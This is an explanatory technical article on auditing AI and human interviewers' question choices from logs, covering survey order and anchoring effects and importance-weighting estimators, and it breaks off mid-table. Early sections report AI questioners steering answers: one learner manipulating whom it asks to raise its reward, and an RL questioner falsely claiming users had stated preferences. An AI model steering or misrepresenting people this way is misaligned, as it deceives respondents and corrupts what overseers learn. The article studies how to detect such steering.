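# Off-policy evaluation of adaptive questioning policies from logged human answers

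## What does an auditor want to know from a log of adaptive questions?

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how one decision rule would have turned out from records that a different rule produced. The glossary in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* defines it for medicine as estimating the value of a treatment policy from patients whom doctors treated according to another policy. Firms that run recommendation systems use it to evaluate a new system on old data before testing it live. The methods also apply to interviews, where the decision is which question to ask next.

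An adaptive questioner is a person, program or AI system that chooses each question based on earlier answers. A web survey that sends smokers to one page and non-smokers to another is a simple example. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible one from a small language model. One component decides whether to skip a section or drop a question that the person has already answered in passing, another rewords the scripted questions to fit the conversation, and a third writes follow-ups. The researchers randomly assigned 41 students to this system or a human interviewer, with the same interview guide and chat window. Median interview time was similar, but the AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions. The log they analysed contains 618 question-and-answer pairs from the AI interviews and 291 from the human ones.

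A log of adaptive questions shows an auditor each person's answers to only one sequence of questions. It doesn't show what the same person would have said to a softer follow-up, or to the same follow-up ten minutes earlier. If the auditor suspects that the choice of questions shaped the results, the direct remedy is to run new interviews with a different questioner, but that costs money and is sometimes no longer possible. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) is also motivated by cost. It examines whether people's rankings of one language model's responses can be used to evaluate another model without a second human study.

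An auditor has reason to be suspicious when an AI system learns what people want by asking them, because the system may score better on some answers than on others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine and will adopt whatever career the first parent asked recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by asking the mother first. Both parents answer sincerely, and a log of the conversation would contain nothing false.

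Existing questioners already optimize scores of their own. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a survey chatbot that learns during each conversation which of five kinds of follow-up raises its rating of the replies. It rates them on length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion, but not accuracy. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports cruder behavior in a questioner trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a reward. In a published transcript, it tells the user in every question that "you mentioned" a preference the user had never stated. The simulated users accepted these claims, but real people might have objected.

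Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews that a version of its Claude model held with 80,508 users. Anthropic uses the answers for research and to improve its models, so any effect the questions had on the answers could also affect its products.

### Histories, policies and potential answers

The history, *h*, is everything asked and answered so far in one interview, together with any background facts the questioner uses. A questioning policy gives the probability of each possible next question *q* for each history, written π(*q* | *h*). AURA's policy is partly random: 30% of the time it explores instead of taking the follow-up it currently rates highest. If it explores evenly over its five kinds of follow-up, the highest-rated kind has a probability of 76% and each of the others 6%. One version of the questioner in Bose and colleagues always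 asks the question it predicts will be most informative. Its policy is deterministic, meaning that it gives a single question a probability of one.

The logging policy is the one that produced the log. The target policy is a different one, and the auditor wants to estimate the answers that would have been recorded under it. The technical literature also calls these the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy", respectively (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026). The auditor usually picks the target policy, which might be a neutral script, last year's questionnaire, or the same AI interviewer with one disputed habit removed.

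A potential answer is the answer a person would give on a particular route, whether or not the interview took it. *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs, 2014) applies this idea to surveys that reach people by different means, such as telephone and web. It gives each respondent two rows of data, one per means of contact. The row for the means that wasn't used is counterfactual and stays empty. An adaptive interview needs many more rows. If the questioner picks one of two questions at each of ten points, a person has 1,024 possible routes, and the log fills in only one of them.

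*Y*(π) is the answer a person would give if policy π ran the whole interview. Its average over the population, *V*(π) = E[*Y*(π)], is the value of the policy. The notation comes from medicine, where *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* (Norwood, Davidian and Laber, 2024) applies it to rules for treating patients in stages. One example is a trial of training for cancer pain, in which the second treatment a patient could receive depended on the first and on whether it had cut the pain by 30%. A higher value is better in that setting, but the value of a questioning policy is just the average answer it would record, and a higher average is not in itself better.

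A small invented survey shows how the pieces fit. Everyone gets the same first question, and half say yes. The follow-up asks whether the person supports a certain proposal, and the questioner can put it in wording F or wording G. Support depends on the wording and on the first answer:

| Answer to question 1 | Share of respondents | Support if asked in wording F | Support if asked in wording G |
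|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| No | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The target policy always uses wording G. Its true value is half of 50% plus half of 30%, which is 40%. A policy that always used F would record 55%. The table lists average potential answers, so an auditor would never have the complete table. We can use it here to check whether a method that uses only a log gives 40%.

### Three quantities an auditor might want

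An auditor's simplest request is for the mean answer to one item under the target policy, which is the 40% in the example. The number is that mean only if the target policy runs the interview from the first question. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates something narrower. It uses the logs of an AI health coach to score alternative choices of tool and style at each turn, given the state of the conversation at that turn, and states that it does not provide an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. These scores don't account for the different conversations that another coach would have led people into by the fifth turn.

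An auditor often wants to know about a conclusion drawn from the whole interview. Anthropic had Claude assign each person a single main wish for AI, and the published ranking is based on those assignments. The questioner in Bose and colleagues asks five questions and then predicts a full profile of the user's preferences, including ones it never asked about. Suppose a system in the running example files a person as a firm supporter only after a yes to both questions. It would file 25% of people that way under the target policy and 35% under a policy that always used F. Neither figure can be computed from the item mean alone. The auditor also has to keep the filing rule fixed while changing the questions, because changing the rule would change the percentages even if the questions stayed the same.

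An accusation of steering concerns the difference between two policies. Suppose the logging policy used wording F after a yes and wording G after a no. It would record 50% support, the average of 70% and 30%, which differs from the target policy's result by 10 percentage points. This difference can be more reliable than either figure. If people overstate their support by five points regardless of wording, both figures are wrong, but the difference is still 10 points.

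Armstrong and colleagues turn the difference into a formal test. They call a way of learning preferences riggable if the preference it can expect to arrive at depends on the learner's policy, which here means that some pair of questioning policies would lead to different inferred preferences on average. Because the test compares averages, it can show no difference between two policies even when there are large effects on individuals that cancel out. Suppose that the mother and the father are each equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of each other. Asking either parent then gives the same expected result, so the process counts as unriggable. Yet in half of all families the parents disagree, and there the child's career depends on which parent is asked.

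### Recorded answers are not preferences

The 40% is the true value of the target policy, meaning the share of people who would be recorded as supporters under it. The share who actually support the proposal may be different, because wording G might be the loaded one. In *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) write X for the true value of a variable and X\* for the value the survey obtained. Off-policy evaluation concerns only X\*, because it predicts what another questioner would have recorded, including any errors.

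Some of those errors come from the conversation itself. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 people to versions of a survey chatbot. In one version, the chatbot categorised each person's open answer and asked them to confirm the category. People tended to agree with the chatbot, which slightly increased the number of wrong categorisations. Even a perfect estimate of what that chatbot would record would include these extra errors.

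Respondents may not have a settled preference. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are most on their minds at that moment. If so, the 55% under wording F and the 40% under wording G could both be fair reports of the same divided public, and it would be a mistake to ask which one is right.

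In Anthropic's interviews, many people began by talking about productivity, then named other priorities when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. For example, a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. The follow-up may have uncovered a deeper wish, or it may have encouraged people to name a nobler one. An auditor might be able to estimate how many people would have said they wanted family time if they hadn't been asked the follow-up. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor would need other evidence, such as what those people do with a free evening.

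### Route effects and selection effects

Recorded answers to two questions can differ because of a route effect or a selection effect. A route effect is a change in a person's answer caused by the earlier questions or by how the questioner worded the current one. A selection effect is a difference in recorded answers that arises because different people got the different questions. Anthropic suspects a route effect in its own study, where the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive. A selection effect can arise without the questioner steering anyone, as when a housing survey asks tenants about rent and owners about mortgages and finds different levels of worry.

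Tomova and colleagues describe the same two effects in surveys that mix face-to-face and web interviews, where the interview method can affect both how people answer and who responds by that method. A person may admit to less drinking with an interviewer in the room, and heavy internet users are more likely to choose the web form.

The running example shows how a log can mix the two effects. The logging policy uses F after a yes and G after a no. In its log, 70% of the people who got F support the proposal, compared with 30% of those who got G. This 40-point gap overstates the effect of wording F, since switching the wording for the same people moves support by only 20 points in the yes group and 10 in the no group.

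Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues give a formula that splits such a gap into a selection effect and a wording effect. With wording F as the benchmark, the selection effect is the difference between the two groups when both get F, which is 70% minus 40%, or 30 points. The remaining 10 points are the drop in the no group when G replaces F. With G as the benchmark, the selection effect is 50% minus 30%, or 20 points, and the wording accounts for the other 20. Both splits are correct, so a claim that "half the gap is due to the wording" is meaningful only if it specifies the benchmark.

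Computing either split requires a number that this log lacks. The log contains the 70% and the 30%, but not the 40% that the no group would have given under F or the 50% that the yes group would have given under G. It would look the same if the wording made no difference and the first question had simply sorted supporters from opponents, or if the two groups were identical and the wording caused the whole difference. Importance weighting, which counts some logged interviews more heavily than others to imitate the target policy, can distinguish these explanations only if the logging policy sometimes used the other wording after the same answer.

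### Leaving the interview counts as a response

People also react to questions by skipping them or quitting the interview. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, participants skipped 22 messages, all in interviews led by the AI. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports on 1,039 people randomly assigned to a voice interview, a text interview or a choice between the two. Drop-out was concentrated among those who had to use voice, and those given a choice overwhelmingly chose text.

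If an analyst keeps only the finished interviews, the questioner can change the results by changing who finishes. Suppose that 100 people in the yes group get wording G, and 50 of them support the proposal. The questioner then adds a hectoring preamble that changes nobody's opinion but drives away 20 of the 50 who do not support the proposal. Support among the remaining 80 is 62.5%, so the preamble appears to have persuaded people.

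Treating "skipped" and "left" as responses with their own codes fixes this problem. Every person who starts then has a potential response on every route, and the item mean becomes the share of all starters who recorded support. In the example, that share is still 50%, and the 20% who left are reported beside it. The departures now correctly appear as a route effect of the preamble.

Auditors need to treat lost records separately from nonresponse. *AI Conversational Interviewing* could not link the survey and interview records of about a quarter of its respondents because it relied on identifiers entered by hand. Those people had responded, but the log has a gap. In the running example, everyone answers both questions and no records are lost.

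## Do recorded answers depend on the questions that came before?

We can't separate a route effect from a selection effect using the log in the running example, but we could with an experiment that picks each person's first question by coin flip. The people on the two routes would then be alike on average, so a difference in their answers too big to be sampling noise would have to be a route effect.

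In a well-known example from 1950, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries, and whether those countries should admit American reporters. According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), 36% said yes to admitting the Communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% when it came second. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to refuse it to the other.

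The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser distinguished consistency effects, in which the answers to two questions move closer, from contrast effects, in which they move apart. An auditor who knows only the order of two questions therefore can't assume the direction of the effect. But for some standard opinion questions, the auditor may find that pollsters have already tried both orders. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) gathers 72 experiments, 26 of which pair approval of the president with satisfaction with the country.

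### Unfolding brackets

The most detailed evidence concerns amounts of money. In AHEAD, a survey of Americans aged 70 and over, 46% of stock owners couldn't or wouldn't say what their shares were worth. An interviewer can then ask whether the amount is above some figure, and continue with a higher figure after a yes or a lower one after a no, until the answers place the amount in a range. Survey researchers call this sequence unfolding brackets. It is a simple adaptive questioning policy, and it is deterministic once someone has picked the first figure.

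In 1995 the AHEAD researchers picked the first figure at random. *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly* (Hurd, McFadden and colleagues, 1998) describes how 4,855 people each got one of seven versions of some questions about household spending and savings. The final ranges were the same in every version, so the distribution of answers would have been the same too if the route to those ranges had no effect. According to *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997), the median for spending rose from about $860 a month to about $1,490 as the first figure rose from $500 to $5,000.

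That summary slightly overstates the effect. The $860 matches the median for a group whose interviewers began with an open question and used brackets only for people who didn't answer it, so selection may have lowered it. Four other groups went straight to brackets, and comparing them avoids the problem:

| First figure | Median reported monthly spending |
|---|---|
| $500 | $895 |
| $1,000 | $1,146 |
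| $2,000 | $1,415 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 |

The median still rises by more than 60%. In the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which adds up spending category by category, the median for households of this age was $1,224, in the middle of the range.

Savings followed a less regular pattern. The median was about $12,000 for first figures of $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000. It rose to over $19,000 for a first figure of $10,000 and to $24,670 for $50,000, then fell to $19,490 for $200,000. Smith's explanation is that few people have that much in a savings account, so respondents may not take the figure seriously as a hint.

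### People who had already answered

A second experiment tested people who differed in how much they knew. In 1996, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a longitudinal survey, asked Americans aged about 55 to 65 about the value of their homes. The experiment covered 7,387 people and had nine treatments, each pairing one of three first figures ($50,000, $100,000 or $150,000) with one of three wordings. Two of the wordings were yes-or-no questions, such as "Would it be more than $100,000?" The third, balanced wording asked whether the value was less or more than the figure.

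One person in each household, the financial respondent, had stated the home's value earlier in the interview. Hurd found that the first figure had no consistent effect on these people's answers, but it did affect those of their spouses, who had not stated a value. With the balanced wording, the spouses' median was about $90,000 when the first figure was $50,000 or $100,000, and about $100,000 when it was $150,000.

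The experiment randomized the figure people heard but not who was the financial respondent. It therefore shows that the figure changed the spouses' answers, but it can't establish why the financial respondents' answers didn't change. The financial respondents had just given a number that they only had to remember, and they also knew more about the household's money. Hurd gives more weight to the earlier answer as the explanation. If he is right, an early open question can protect later answers from being steered, which is itself a route effect.

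### Why a comparison without randomisation would mislead

Without random first figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the first figure from differences between people who went through the brackets and people who stated an amount. In the first wave of the HRS, the median shareholding was $18,000 among owners who stated an amount and $20,000 among those who went through brackets starting at $25,000. The $25,000 may have pulled answers upward, but people who refuse to state an amount also seem to be richer, so the gap could have appeared even if the first figure had no effect.

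Hurd got further by using a change in the questionnaire between the first and second waves, when the first figure for checking and savings accounts went from $5,000 to $50,000. The median among people who stated an amount stayed at $5,000, while the median among people who went through brackets rose from $5,000 to $10,000. This is good evidence of a route effect if the same kinds of people declined to state an amount both times. Hurd couldn't confirm that they did, and he concluded that only randomizing the first figure reliably separates the two effects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had said in 1993 that "collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent," a remark that Hurd and colleagues put at the head of their paper.

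### Anchoring or yes-saying?

A high first figure could raise answers in two ways. In anchoring, people who are unsure of an amount treat the figure as a hint and move their estimate toward it. In yes-saying, or acquiescence, people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. An auditor needs to know which is raising the answers, because rewording the question can remove yes-saying but not anchoring.

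Van Soest and Hurd (2004), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, found a way to tell them apart in the AHEAD spending data. Interviewers had asked a random part of the sample an open question first, and used brackets only if the person didn't answer it. Everyone else went straight to brackets. People who answer open questions may well spend more or less than people who don't, but the open-question sample contains both kinds, in the same proportions as the brackets-only sample. If everyone answers correctly, the share of people below any given amount should therefore be the same in both samples. The test uses only the open answers and the answers to the first bracket question:

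| First figure | Share below it, open question first | Share below it, brackets only |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| $1,000 | 49.0% | 41.7% |
| $2,000 | 79.4% | 70.1% |

The gap grows with the dollar figure in the question, as expected if yes-saying causes it. Yes-saying produces a wrong answer only when the correct answer is no, and few households spend less than $500 a month. If about 17% of people say yes regardless, roughly 3% of the brackets-only sample answer wrongly at $500, 9% at $1,000 and 15% at $2,000. The gaps in the table are smaller than these percentages because some people in the open-question sample also answered brackets.

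If anchoring at the first question made people misjudge which side of the figure they fall on, they would err in both directions rather than only toward yes, and too many would place themselves below $500. When van Soest and Hurd allowed for both kinds of error, they estimated yes-saying at 17% and two-way errors at 2%, and the estimate for two-way errors was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

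However, the 17% can't apply to every figure. Van Soest and Hurd had to leave the group that heard $5,000 first out of the test because nobody in the open-question sample started at that amount. Only 5.9% of this group said yes, but the share would have been at least 17% if 17% of people agreed with any figure. People seem less ready to say yes to a figure that is hard to believe, much as the $200,000 starting point for savings raised answers less than the $50,000 one did.

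The test also does not rule out anchoring at later questions. Suppose a person spends $1,500 a month and the interviewer starts at $5,000. The person correctly says no, but their own estimate then moves 36% of the way toward $5,000, the shift found in one study of what people would pay for cleaner water. Their estimate is now $2,760, so they wrongly say yes when the interviewer asks about $2,000. The median can therefore depend on the first figure even if every first answer is correct.

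### Experiments with chatbots

People also tend to say yes to chatbots. In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, a chatbot proposed a category for each open answer, and respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the proposals, depending on the question. Human coders reviewing a sample of the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Respondents know better than coders what they meant, so yes-saying may not explain the whole gap. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers. The effect on the overall results was modest, because most categories that were common with the chatbot's suggestions were also common without them.

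Earlier questions can affect later answers even when they concern a different subject. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot ask 1,648 people about their preferences and then present a choice. Some people got easy early questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several musicians. The chatbot gave them the first musician's fee and rating, described each later musician by reference to the earlier ones, and then asked them to remember the last one's details.

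People who got the hard questions reported more mental effort. In some later choices, they were also more swayed by how the chatbot described the options or by which option it presented as the status quo. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 756 people, which found shifts in the expected direction, but the status quo bias was significant in only one case. A long or tiring interview may therefore change later answers, but not reliably.

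These chatbots ask people prepared questions in a fixed order. There is less evidence about AI interviewers that improvise. Guven and colleagues randomised whether a person or an AI system led the interview, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of any particular sequence of questions.

### When are route effects large?

Route effects are largest when people have to work out an answer on the spot. The AHEAD interviewers asked for a single number covering everything a household had spent in the past month, from rent to entertainment. Smith thought spending and savings were probably worst cases, and expected smaller effects for income, education or the value of a house.

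Later HRS data on wealth largely support him. In 1998 the interviewers picked the first figure at random from three and used balanced wording, so the question did not encourage a yes. *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data* (Juster, Cao and colleagues, 2006) examined nine kinds of asset and one of debt, and concluded that bias from the first figure was not a major concern. It made 40 comparisons of average holdings between one first figure and the next higher one. The average was higher with the higher figure in 24 comparisons and lower in 16, where chance alone would give about 20 of each.

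The first figure had a statistically significant effect only for debts and for checking and savings accounts. Juster and colleagues suggest that people were unsure which accounts to count and which debts they had already mentioned. They also point out that someone who refuses to state an amount may know it, and so would not need the first figure as a hint.

Their data can't rule out sizeable effects on other assets. Among people who said they didn't know what their real estate was worth, the average value rose 42%, from about $168,000 to $238,000, as the first figure rose from $2,500 to $500,000. But a few very rich households can dominate such averages, and the effect of the first figure was not statistically significant in the analysis of 571 owners.

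Some people may also be more prone to yes-saying than others. Van Soest and Hurd estimated yes-saying at 7% among people who rated their own memory as very good or excellent and 23% among the rest, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A questioner that asks less certain people different questions may therefore be changing the questions for the people whose answers depend on them most.

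Some methods for analyzing logged answers assume that asking one question does not change the answer a person would give to another. This no-direct-effect assumption is reasonable for facts that people know well or have just stated, provided the wording is neutral. It is much riskier when an AI interviewer asks about hopes, values or an unfamiliar policy, because people may be forming their answers during the conversation.

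## How does importance weighting estimate the answers another policy would have recorded?

Importance weighting requires a questioner that made some of its choices at random, with known probabilities. The auditor gives an interview more weight if the target policy was more likely than the logging policy to ask those questions, and less weight if it was less likely to. The method doesn't require the no-direct-effect assumption, so people's answers can depend on everything the questioner asked earlier, even in ways the auditor doesn't understand.

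Suppose the questioner in the running example had chosen its wording partly at random. After a yes to question 1, it used wording F 80% of the time and wording G 20%. After a no, it used F 30% of the time and G 70%. If 1,000 interviews matched these percentages exactly, the log would look like this:

| Answer to question 1 | Wording | Interviews | Supporters | Weight if the target is "always G" |
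|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | F | 400 | 280 | 0 |
| Yes | G | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| No | F | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| No | G | 350 | 105 | 1.43 |

The mean of the answers recorded under the logging policy is 49.5%. Averaging only the 450 people who got wording G gives 34.4%, well below that wording's true value of 40%. This is a selection effect, because 350 of the 450 had said no to question 1, and those people are less supportive under either wording.

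The weights correct for this selection. The target policy always uses wording G, whereas the logging policy used it with probability 0.2 after a yes and 0.7 after a no. Each of the 100 interviews with G after a yes therefore counts as 1/0.2 = 5, and each of the 350 with G after a no counts as 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The weighted number of supporters is 5 × 50 + 1.43 × 105 ≈ 400, or 40% of 1,000. Interviews with wording F get a weight of zero because the target policy would never have produced them.

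### Why the answers drop out of the weight

The probability of an interview is a product of two kinds of terms, one for the questioner's choices and one for the person's answers. Write *h*ₜ for the history just before question *t*, *q*ₜ for the question and *a*ₜ for the answer. If the logging policy π₀ asks *k* questions, the probability of a particular interview is

P₀ = p(*h*₁) × π₀(*q*₁ | *h*₁) × p(*a*₁ | *h*₁, *q*₁) × … × π₀(*q*ₖ | *h*ₖ) × p(*a*ₖ | *h*ₖ, *q*ₖ)

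The first term is the probability of meeting a person with these background facts. If the questioner also decides when to stop, "stop" counts as one of the possible next questions.

Under the target policy π, the same interview has a probability P that differs only in the question-choice terms. A person with a given history who hears a given question answers in the same way whichever policy picked it. Dividing P by P₀ therefore cancels every p term and leaves the importance weight:

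*w* = [π(*q*₁ | *h*₁) / π₀(*q*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [π(*q*ₖ | *h*ₖ) / π₀(*q*ₖ | *h*ₖ)]

The method depends on this cancellation because nobody knows the chance that a particular person will say yes after a particular conversation, while the designer of a questioner can know the chance that it will ask a particular question. Each denominator is a selection probability, also called a propensity. In the running example, the first question is the same under both policies, so its ratio is 1 and only the choice of wording matters.

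The proof that the weighted average is right takes one line. Let *Y* be any number computed from an interview. Its weighted average over all the interviews the logging policy could produce is

E₀[*w* *Y*] = Σ P₀ × (P / P₀) × *Y* = Σ P × *Y* = *V*(π)

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) proves the same identity from potential outcomes. Because *Y* can be any number, the method also covers conclusions drawn from whole interviews. For example, a system might classify people as firm supporters if they answer yes to both questions. The log has 50 such people with wording G, each with a weight of 5, so the estimate is 250 in 1,000, which is the correct 25%.

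The identity makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated logs equals the true value. An auditor has only one log, and the estimate from that log can be far from the true value.

### What has to be true of the log

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists consistency, positivity and sequential exchangeability as three conditions for this kind of estimate. In an interview, consistency means that the logged answer is the one the person would have given if the target policy had asked them the same sequence of questions. It fails if "wording G" was shown as text on a screen when the answer was logged but the target policy would speak it aloud.

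Support, also called positivity, requires π₀(*q* | *h*) to be above zero wherever π(*q* | *h*) is, at least for histories the target policy can reach. Otherwise the sum in the proof leaves out interviews that the target policy would produce. The lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) point out that if two policies systematically disagree in some fraction of cases, an error of about that size is generally unavoidable. Adaptive questioners often lack support, as a later section explains.

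Sequential exchangeability, which Namkoong and colleagues call sequential ignorability, requires that the questioner not base its choices on anything that is missing from the recorded history and also predicts the answers. Namkoong and colleagues give a small example of the damage such hidden inputs cause, adapted here to an interview. Half of all respondents are enthusiasts, and the questions do not affect any person's final verdict. The interviewer works by voice and can hear enthusiasm, but the log keeps only the transcript. At each step, the interviewer asks an upbeat question with a probability of two-thirds if the person is an enthusiast and one-third if not.

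An auditor who works out the selection probabilities from the transcripts will find a large effect that doesn't exist. With one question, the estimated share of enthusiasts under an always-upbeat policy is 67%. With five questions, it is 97%, and the estimate for a policy that never asks upbeat questions is 3%. The true share is 50% under both policies. A bigger log doesn't help, because the people who heard five upbeat questions in a row were nearly all enthusiasts. The error would disappear if the system had saved the probability it used at each choice, even without the audio.

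The respondents must also come from the population the auditor cares about. Agarwal and Kakade note that an off-policy estimate describes what would have happened at the time of data collection, and predicts the future only if nothing relevant changes. A log from March can show what a neutral script would have recorded in March, but not what it would record in December if opinion moved over the summer.

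Finally, one interview must not affect another. Someone who overhears a spouse's interview may repeat the spouse's figure, so the answer depends on questions that are not in that person's own history. Questioners can also link interviews by learning from one respondent what to ask the next. If the logging policy did this, the weights are still correct as long as each uses the probabilities in force at the time, but the interviews are no longer independent, and simple formulas for the margin of error may fail.

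A target policy that learns between respondents is harder to evaluate, because its question to the fiftieth person depends on the first 49 answers. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues handle such policies in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* by building a simulated history. Their algorithm goes through the log and adds each record to the history with a probability that depends on how likely the target policy was to make the same choice. The method assumes that earlier rounds don't affect later results. This is reasonable if every round is a new person answering one question, but route effects violate it if the rounds are successive questions to the same person.

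### How much information is left after weighting

Weighting makes a log less informative than its size suggests. In the running example, 550 interviews get a weight of zero, and 100 of the others supply half of the total weight. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 3,214, so the effective sample size is about 311. By this measure, the 1,000 logged interviews give roughly as much information about wording G as 311 new interviews conducted under the target policy.

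The loss depends on how far the target policy is from the logging policy. The same log can evaluate several target policies, each with its own weights:

| Target policy | Estimated support | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| F after a yes, G after a no | 50% | 747 |
| Always F | 55% | 436 |
| Always G | 40% | 311 |

The policy in the top row usually makes the same choice as the logging policy, so most of the log remains useful.

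*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula's derivation and shows that it depends on several approximations. As one result, the formula ignores the answers, although the same weights can be adequate for one question and very poor for another. The formula works tolerably well in the running example, where the exact equivalent is about 297 new interviews for the version of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, but only 184 for the plain version.

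The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is unreliable. If, by an unlikely chance, none of the people who said yes got wording G, all the remaining weights would be equal and the effective sample size would rise to about 350. The estimate would be based entirely on people who had said no, and dividing by the sum of the weights would put it at 30%. Checking the average weight would reveal the problem, because weights average 1 in expectation and here they would average 0.5.

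The standard error of the plain estimate is 3.6 percentage points, which gives a conventional 95% interval of about 7 points either way. That interval assumes the weighted average follows a bell curve, which is doubtful if a few interviews have most of the total weight. Agarwal and Kakade derive bounds that avoid this assumption. One uses only the largest possible weight, and in this example it allows an error of up to 21 points. Another also uses the variance and allows up to 11. Jiang and Li (2015) remark in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so analysts use the bell curve anyway.

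### Other ways to use the weights

The plain estimator is the average of *w* × *Y* over the *n* interviews. Statisticians have several alternatives, most of which reduce the random error but have some other drawback.

Per-question weighting drops the part of the weight that can't matter. A later question cannot change an earlier answer, so an estimate of the answer to question *j* needs only the ratios up to question *j*:

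estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *W*ⱼ *Y*ⱼ, where *W*ⱼ is the product of the first *j* ratios

For a single item, leaving later question choices out of the weight adds no bias and never increases the variance. If the item comes third in a ten-question interview, the auditor can ignore the last seven choices.

The advantage of per-decision weights is less certain for a score that adds up several answers. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) uses two-step examples to test the common belief that per-decision weights are always better. Switching from whole-sequence to per-decision weights raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.24 in one example and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.45 in another. The variance can rise because the weighted answers are correlated with one another, and per-decision weights can make those correlations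 worse.

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of interviews:

estimate = Σ *w* *Y* / Σ *w*

The self-normalised estimate helps when chance gives a wording to more or fewer people than expected. Suppose 120 of the people who said yes got wording G instead of the expected 100, and half of them supported the proposal as before. The plain estimate jumps to 45%, because the weights now add up to 1,100 but it still divides by 1,000. The self-normalised estimate divides by 1,100 and comes to 40.9%. It also can't exceed 100%, whereas the plain estimate can. However, it has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows and is about 0.02 points in this example.

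Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, recommend a different correction. It subtracts a fixed baseline β from every answer before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

estimate = β + (1/*n*) Σ *w* (*Y* − β)

This estimate is unbiased for any β chosen in advance. Jeunen and Gupta prove that with the best β, it is at least as accurate as self-normalising once the log is large enough, and usually more accurate. The best β is the covariance of *w* and *wY* divided by the variance of *w*, which is 0.48 in the running example. The standard error there falls only slightly, from 2.84 points to 2.82. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains where the two policies differ more, but still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small logs.

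Clipping replaces any weight *w* above a cap *c* with *c*. A stricter variant discards those interviews. Both limit how much one interview can influence the result, but they undercount people whom the logging policy rarely questioned the way the target policy would. With a cap of 3, the self-normalised estimate in the running example averages 37.5%, which is too low because the capped group is more supportive. The standard error falls to 2.5 points, but a larger log does not reduce the bias. A cap does little harm if it rarely applies. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* sets the cap at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

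Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a response model, which predicts a person's answer from the history and the question. Let *m*(*h*, *q*) be the prediction, and let *v*(*h*) be its average over the questions the target policy might ask next. For a single choice of question,

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*h*) + *w* (*Y* − *m*(*h*, *q*))]

The model supplies a first guess for everyone, and the weighted errors of the model correct it. Jiang and Li extended the idea to sequences. In an interview, *m*(*h*ₜ, *q*ₜ) then predicts the final result if the target policy takes over after question *t*. The calculation starts from the recorded result, *D*ₖ₊₁ = *Y*, and works backwards through the interview:

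*D*ₜ = *v*(*h*ₜ) + [π(*q*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / π₀(*q*ₜ | *h*ₜ)] × (*D*ₜ₊₁ − *m*(*h*ₜ, *q*ₜ))

The estimate is the average of *D*₁ over the log. If the selection probabilities are correct, it is unbiased even with a bad model, provided the auditor fitted the model to other interviews. A common way to do this is to split the log in half, fit a model on each half and apply it to the other. The estimate is also unbiased if the model is correct but the selection probabilities are wrong, and the name refers to this second protection.

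This table compares the estimators in the running example, including the uneven log in which 120 people got wording G after a yes:

| Estimator | Average over many logs | Standard error, in points | Estimate from the uneven log |
|---|---|---|---|
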